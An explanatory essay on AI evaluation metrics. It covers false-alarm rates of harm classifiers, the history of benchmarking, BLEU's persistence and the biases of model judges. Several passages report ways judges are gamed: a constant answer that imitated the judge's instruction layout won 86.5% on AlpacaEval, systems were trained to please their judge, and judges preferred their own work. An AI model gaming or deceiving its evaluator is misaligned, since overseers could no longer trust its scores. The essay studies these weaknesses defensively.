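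Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 99% and its F1 score is 0.97.

Now suppose one real message in 10,000 is harmful. A million messages include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the messages it flags are harmful, and its F1 score is 0.02, although the classifier has not changed.

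AUROC does not show this, because it compares random harmful messages with random harmless ones and so stays the same however rare the harmful ones are. The false alarm rate on real traffic is more useful, and some developers now publish it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block requests for dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. With the filters, a model refused more than 95% of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around its safeguards. On real traffic, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a later version.

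The table counts all of those refusals as false alarms, but some may have been justified, so the true false alarm rates could be slightly lower. It also assumes that a classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages in a million.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% | 0.27 |
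| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 0.64 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise F1 on the balanced test only from 0.97 to about 0.974, but in use it would remove 99% of the false alarms. Confirming such a low rate takes tens of thousands of harmless messages, just as detecting rare harmful answers takes many prompts.

How much harm low precision does depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends a message to a slower and more accurate check, a 1% false alarm rate means that the second check has to examine about 10,000 messages instead of a million. If the second check also caught 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless messages would remain, for a precision of 47%. Errors are rarely independent, since an innocent chemistry question that one classifier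 wrongly flags may well be flagged by another. Anthropic's later system uses two such stages, which also makes it cheaper to run. If an alarm instead led a company to ban the user, a precision of 16% would mean that five out of six bans were mistakes.

False alarms can also distort estimates of how common a harm is. In the first example, the classifier flags about 1% of messages, which is 100 times the true rate of harm. A standard correction is

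true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

With the exact figures, this gives the right answer of 0.01%. But if an evaluator believed the false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.12%, which is 12 times the true rate. At 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. When harm is this rare, it is safer to have people review a random sample of the flagged messages, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many the classifier missed.

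## Why the metrics stayed in use, and what model judges kept from them

TREC gives every research group the same documents, the same requests and the same scoring. Speech recognition researchers began working in a similar way in 1987, five years before the first TREC, and the method then spread through AI research. Although it made progress easy to see, it also made metrics hard to replace.

### The shared-task method

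*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the method to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). For decades the agency had funded a small circle of AI researchers but had no formal way to judge their work. Some program managers lacked the expertise to assess a talk, so they watched how nervous the speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted. Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

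In 1985 a program manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition. Teams would build programs for the same task, and DARPA would score them on recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods.

Charles Wayne, another program manager, organized the first competition in 1987. A rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical one from the company BBN. Many linguists had dismissed statistical programs as "dumb engineering", but BBN's got slightly more words right. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Counting correct words settled a dispute that years of argument had not, though everyone knew the measure was crude because it gives a trivial word as much weight as a crucial one.

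Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark of this kind: a prediction problem, a data set split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Anyone who changes the metric can no longer compare their results with earlier entries on the leaderboard, so the other components tend to keep the metric in use.

According to Koch and Peterson, papers eventually needed a state-of-the-art score to be published at the main machine learning venues, though such a score did not guarantee publication. The safest career choice was then to make a small improvement to the best existing system. They credit benchmarking with much of the field's rapid progress, but also blame it for a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. Their publication counts show research on neural networks surging from 2013 while work on other methods stagnated. The counts cannot separate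 the effect of benchmarks from that of faster chips and bigger data sets, which Koch and Peterson also consider important. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarking and the growth of large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which was the strength of large networks, and these networks were so opaque that it became harder to judge them in any other way.

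### What researchers report

The best evidence of the habit comes from translation. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% had no other metric and no human evaluation. That share was 82.1% for 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed 108 new metrics that they said agreed better with human judgment. Apart from the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences in the study.

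The choice of metric sometimes changes which system comes out ahead. In a 2020 competition for Japanese-to-English translation, one system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, a gap that most papers would treat as clear evidence that it was better. The other system scored slightly higher on the character-based metric chrF, and human evaluators ranked it first.

Papers on text generation use many metrics but seldom explain their choice. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a system. It counted 634 uses of metrics under 283 different names, with BLEU and ROUGE the most common. For 76.9% of the uses, researchers gave no reason for choosing the metric. For another 10.3%, their reason was that they were following earlier work, and for only five uses, they said that the metric correlated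 with human judgment. Researchers may have had unstated reasons, but readers could not check them.

### Four explanations

Marie and colleagues suppose that researchers keep BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier ones. Their counts support this. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from other papers, a rare practice before 2015. But these comparisons were often invalid, because BLEU depends on how a program prepares the text. The table shows BLEU scores for two sets of translations after different kinds of processing, which Marie and colleagues applied to both the translations and the references.

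| Processing | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Standardized punctuation and aggressive splitting into words | 27.8 | 39.5 |

Someone who copied the first score and computed the last one could report a gain of more than two points without improving any translations. The free program SacreBLEU has standardized the calculation since 2018, but in 2020 some papers still copied scores without using it.

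Reviewers' expectations are another likely cause, though the evidence is thin. In a public collection of reviews from 2017, Marie and colleagues found a reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR but not BLEU. One review doesn't show that such pressure is common. The survey by Schmidtová and colleagues cites a 2022 study in which researchers felt pushed to report as many metrics as possible. That would help explain why papers keep reporting old metrics after new ones arrive, but not why so many translation papers reported only BLEU.

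Cost explains why researchers prefer automatic scores to human judges. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid nearly £800 for 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in 496 short hotel blurbs written by language models. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample, they found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. But cost cannot explain why researchers chose BLEU over chrF, which is just as cheap.

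Software defaults are the explanation with the weakest support. Most papers in the 2024 survey did not say which version of BLEU they had run, so nobody can tell how many researchers took what their software library offered. Availability alone doesn't explain BLEU's continued use well either, because SacreBLEU could also calculate chrF by the time of the 2021 study. Old data sets may matter more. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that these usually come with a single reference text, which makes an overlap score the obvious thing to compute.

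### The case for an old metric

A fixed formula will give the same output the same score in ten years, but a model judge might not. Kargi and Salinas warn that most leaderboards with model judges rely on closed models, which their owners can withdraw or change without notice. Suppose a company's judge finds harmful content in 5% of a chatbot's answers in January and 3% in June. If the judge changed in between, the company cannot tell whether the chatbot improved or the judge became more lenient. With BLEU, any change in the score must come from the translations, as long as the references and settings stay the same.

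BLEU's faults are also well known. After two decades of criticism, including Reiter's review, careful researchers know not to use it to score single sentences or to compare systems of very different design. A new model judge may have serious faults that nobody has looked for yet.

Simple scores sometimes do better than their reputation suggests. In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues had human judgments for 120 other blurbs, where about 20 people judged whether each one contained an error. They counted how many of a blurb's words also appeared in the hotel's own description. This count had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human judgments. The best trained method, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.67, but an older model of the same kind reached only 0.08.

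On a related task, marking where the errors were, GPT-4o flagged far more errors than people did and o3-mini far fewer. The word count can't be compared directly with the models on this task because it scores only whole blurbs. Both models are also old now. The count compared each blurb with its source rather than with a reference, so it mainly detected information that the hotel had never supplied, and a blurb that reversed a fact by adding "not" could still score well.

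A metric's stability and familiar faults are advantages only if researchers make use of them. A BLEU score is repeatable if the paper gives the settings, but 63.6% of the papers with BLEU in the 2024 survey gave none. Researchers can allow for known faults, but attention to some of them has declined. Dhar and colleagues found that 8.5% of the papers they reviewed from 1981 to 2021 discussed whether better scores lead to better results in practice, compared with 2.5% (two of 80) from 2022 to 2024. None of those 80 papers discussed the risks of moving a metric to a new task. The review was selective, so these figures describe only its sample.

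Conferences do little to fill the gap. Dhar and colleagues compared their 22 concerns with the checklists that two major organizations give to authors. The checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics covers eight of the concerns, and the one from the machine learning conference NeurIPS covers six. The association's checklist covers a metric's implementation and settings, but neither checklist covers whether a metric borrowed from another task still works.

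### Model judges and the same kind of evidence

Model judges have spread quickly. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers and analyzed the 3,334 that dealt with generating open-ended text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used a model judge. In 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation. About 95% still used automatic metrics, so researchers mostly added judges without dropping BLEU and ROUGE.

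Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one, after accounting for year, task and conference. But many researchers who used both did not compare them. In 2025, only 16% of all papers checked a model judge against people, or about a third of the papers that used a judge.

When researchers do validate a judge, they usually check how well its scores correlate with human ratings on a particular task, as they did for BLEU. The rated outputs often come from systems much weaker than those the judge will later grade. For example, Oliva and colleagues list SummEval, a collection of rated summaries published in 2021, among the data used to validate the judging method GPTScore. A judge that spots those summarizers' mistakes may miss the subtler ones of a current model.

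The choice of human raters matters too. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 20 data sets in which models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. This is a bad sign for safety evaluation, where the important errors may be ones only an expert would notice, such as a wrong dose in a confident medical answer.

Model judges also share BLEU's weakness on individual texts. The eight judges that Kargi and Salinas tested ranked whole models much as human voters did. On single comparisons, which could end in a win for either side or a tie, they matched the human vote only 43.8% to 48.5% of the time. When judge and voter both picked a winner, they agreed in 72% to 78% of cases. People also disagree with one another, so no judge could match every vote.

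Some of the high correlation comes from easy cases. The judges graded answers on scales from 1 to 10. The typical gap between grades was about 1.54 points for a model from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter, but about 0.61 for two models from the top quarter. A validation sample that mixes strong and weak models is therefore less useful for measuring how well a judge can separate the leading ones, the comparison that most interests developers.

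Many model judges also keep the older forms of comparison. Some grade an answer by its agreement with a reference, so a bad reference still produces bad grades. Others choose between two answers, and their choices are used to calculate a win rate or an Elo rating, so the results depend on all the assumptions of those methods. A judge's preferences can even be non-transitive, meaning that it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

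### Length and a constant answer

Early model judges favored long answers. AlpacaEval's developers measured the effect by telling GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, to be brief or wordy. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. In 2024 they introduced a length-controlled win rate, which works much like Chatbot Arena's style adjustment and narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. As evidence that the new score was better, they cited its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the old score.

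Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the score in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a program that gave the same answer to every prompt. The program reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Its answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what to compare.

That trick exploited one judge and one set of instructions, and newer judges may well resist it. More importantly, the correlation of 0.98 was measured only on chatbots that were trying to answer the question, so it gives no information about a system that is trying to fool the judge. Validation on honest models likewise cannot show that a judge would catch a model that had learned to deceive it.

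### Self-preference

A judge can also favor its own writing, or writing like it. If two models give equally good answers and the one acting as judge picks its own 60% of the time, it gives itself a lead of about 70 Elo points. Oliva and colleagues mention familiarity as a possible cause. A judge may prefer text it finds easy to predict, which would bring perplexity back into the evaluation unnoticed. The problem is older than chatbots. Dhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained metrics favored output that resembled the models behind them.

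Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. A strong model should usually prefer its own work to a weak model's. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of which answer is better.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, yet in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work. Recent models therefore still show this preference, at least in work of this kind. If a company used such a model to decide whether AI could replace its analysts, the decision would be biased toward AI.

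Kargi and Salinas found self-preference in their data, along with preferences for longer answers and for a particular position in the prompt. But these biases did not by themselves explain why the judges exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models.

### Systems trained to please the judge

Using a different model as the judge does not help if developers have trained their systems on that judge's verdicts. The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 translation evaluation, where COMET-22 agreed better with human ratings once the organizers left out systems probably trained to score well on neural metrics, while BLEU's agreement hardly changed.

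Chatbot developers face the same problem when a model judge supplies the training signal, as it did for harmlessness in constitutional training. If the same judge then tests the finished chatbot, a high score may only show that the chatbot has learned to match the judge's preferences. A judge from another company is a better choice, though it could share some of those preferences if its developers trained it on similar text.

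### Where judges do better than overlap scores

Model judges have a clear advantage when correct answers can differ in wording. On short factual answers, a model judge agreed with people far better than ROUGE-L did. In the 2025 translation results, GPT-4.1 was better than BLEU at comparing whole systems, though worse on single segments.

Model judges can even do better on attention checks than the people they replace. In the hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the checks that three-quarters of the crowdworkers failed. One check was a blurb that promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Running all the models cost less than $100.

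Researchers can also ask model judges about qualities that an overlap score cannot address. Yang and colleagues found that dialogue papers with model judges put particular emphasis on helpfulness and the absence of toxicity. A judge's toxicity grades may still not measure toxicity, and how well judges grade depends on what they assess. In the papers that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, judges had moderately high correlations with people on overall quality, but the typical correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A researcher who validates a judge on overall quality therefore still has to test it separately on harmlessness.

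Evaluators can reduce some of the known biases. Kargi and Salinas showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict flipped. All eight judges were models that anyone can download, so another team could run the same judge years later. This gives a judge much of BLEU's stability, but chatbots will keep improving while the saved judge stays the same, and it will eventually have to grade answers that are better than any it could write.
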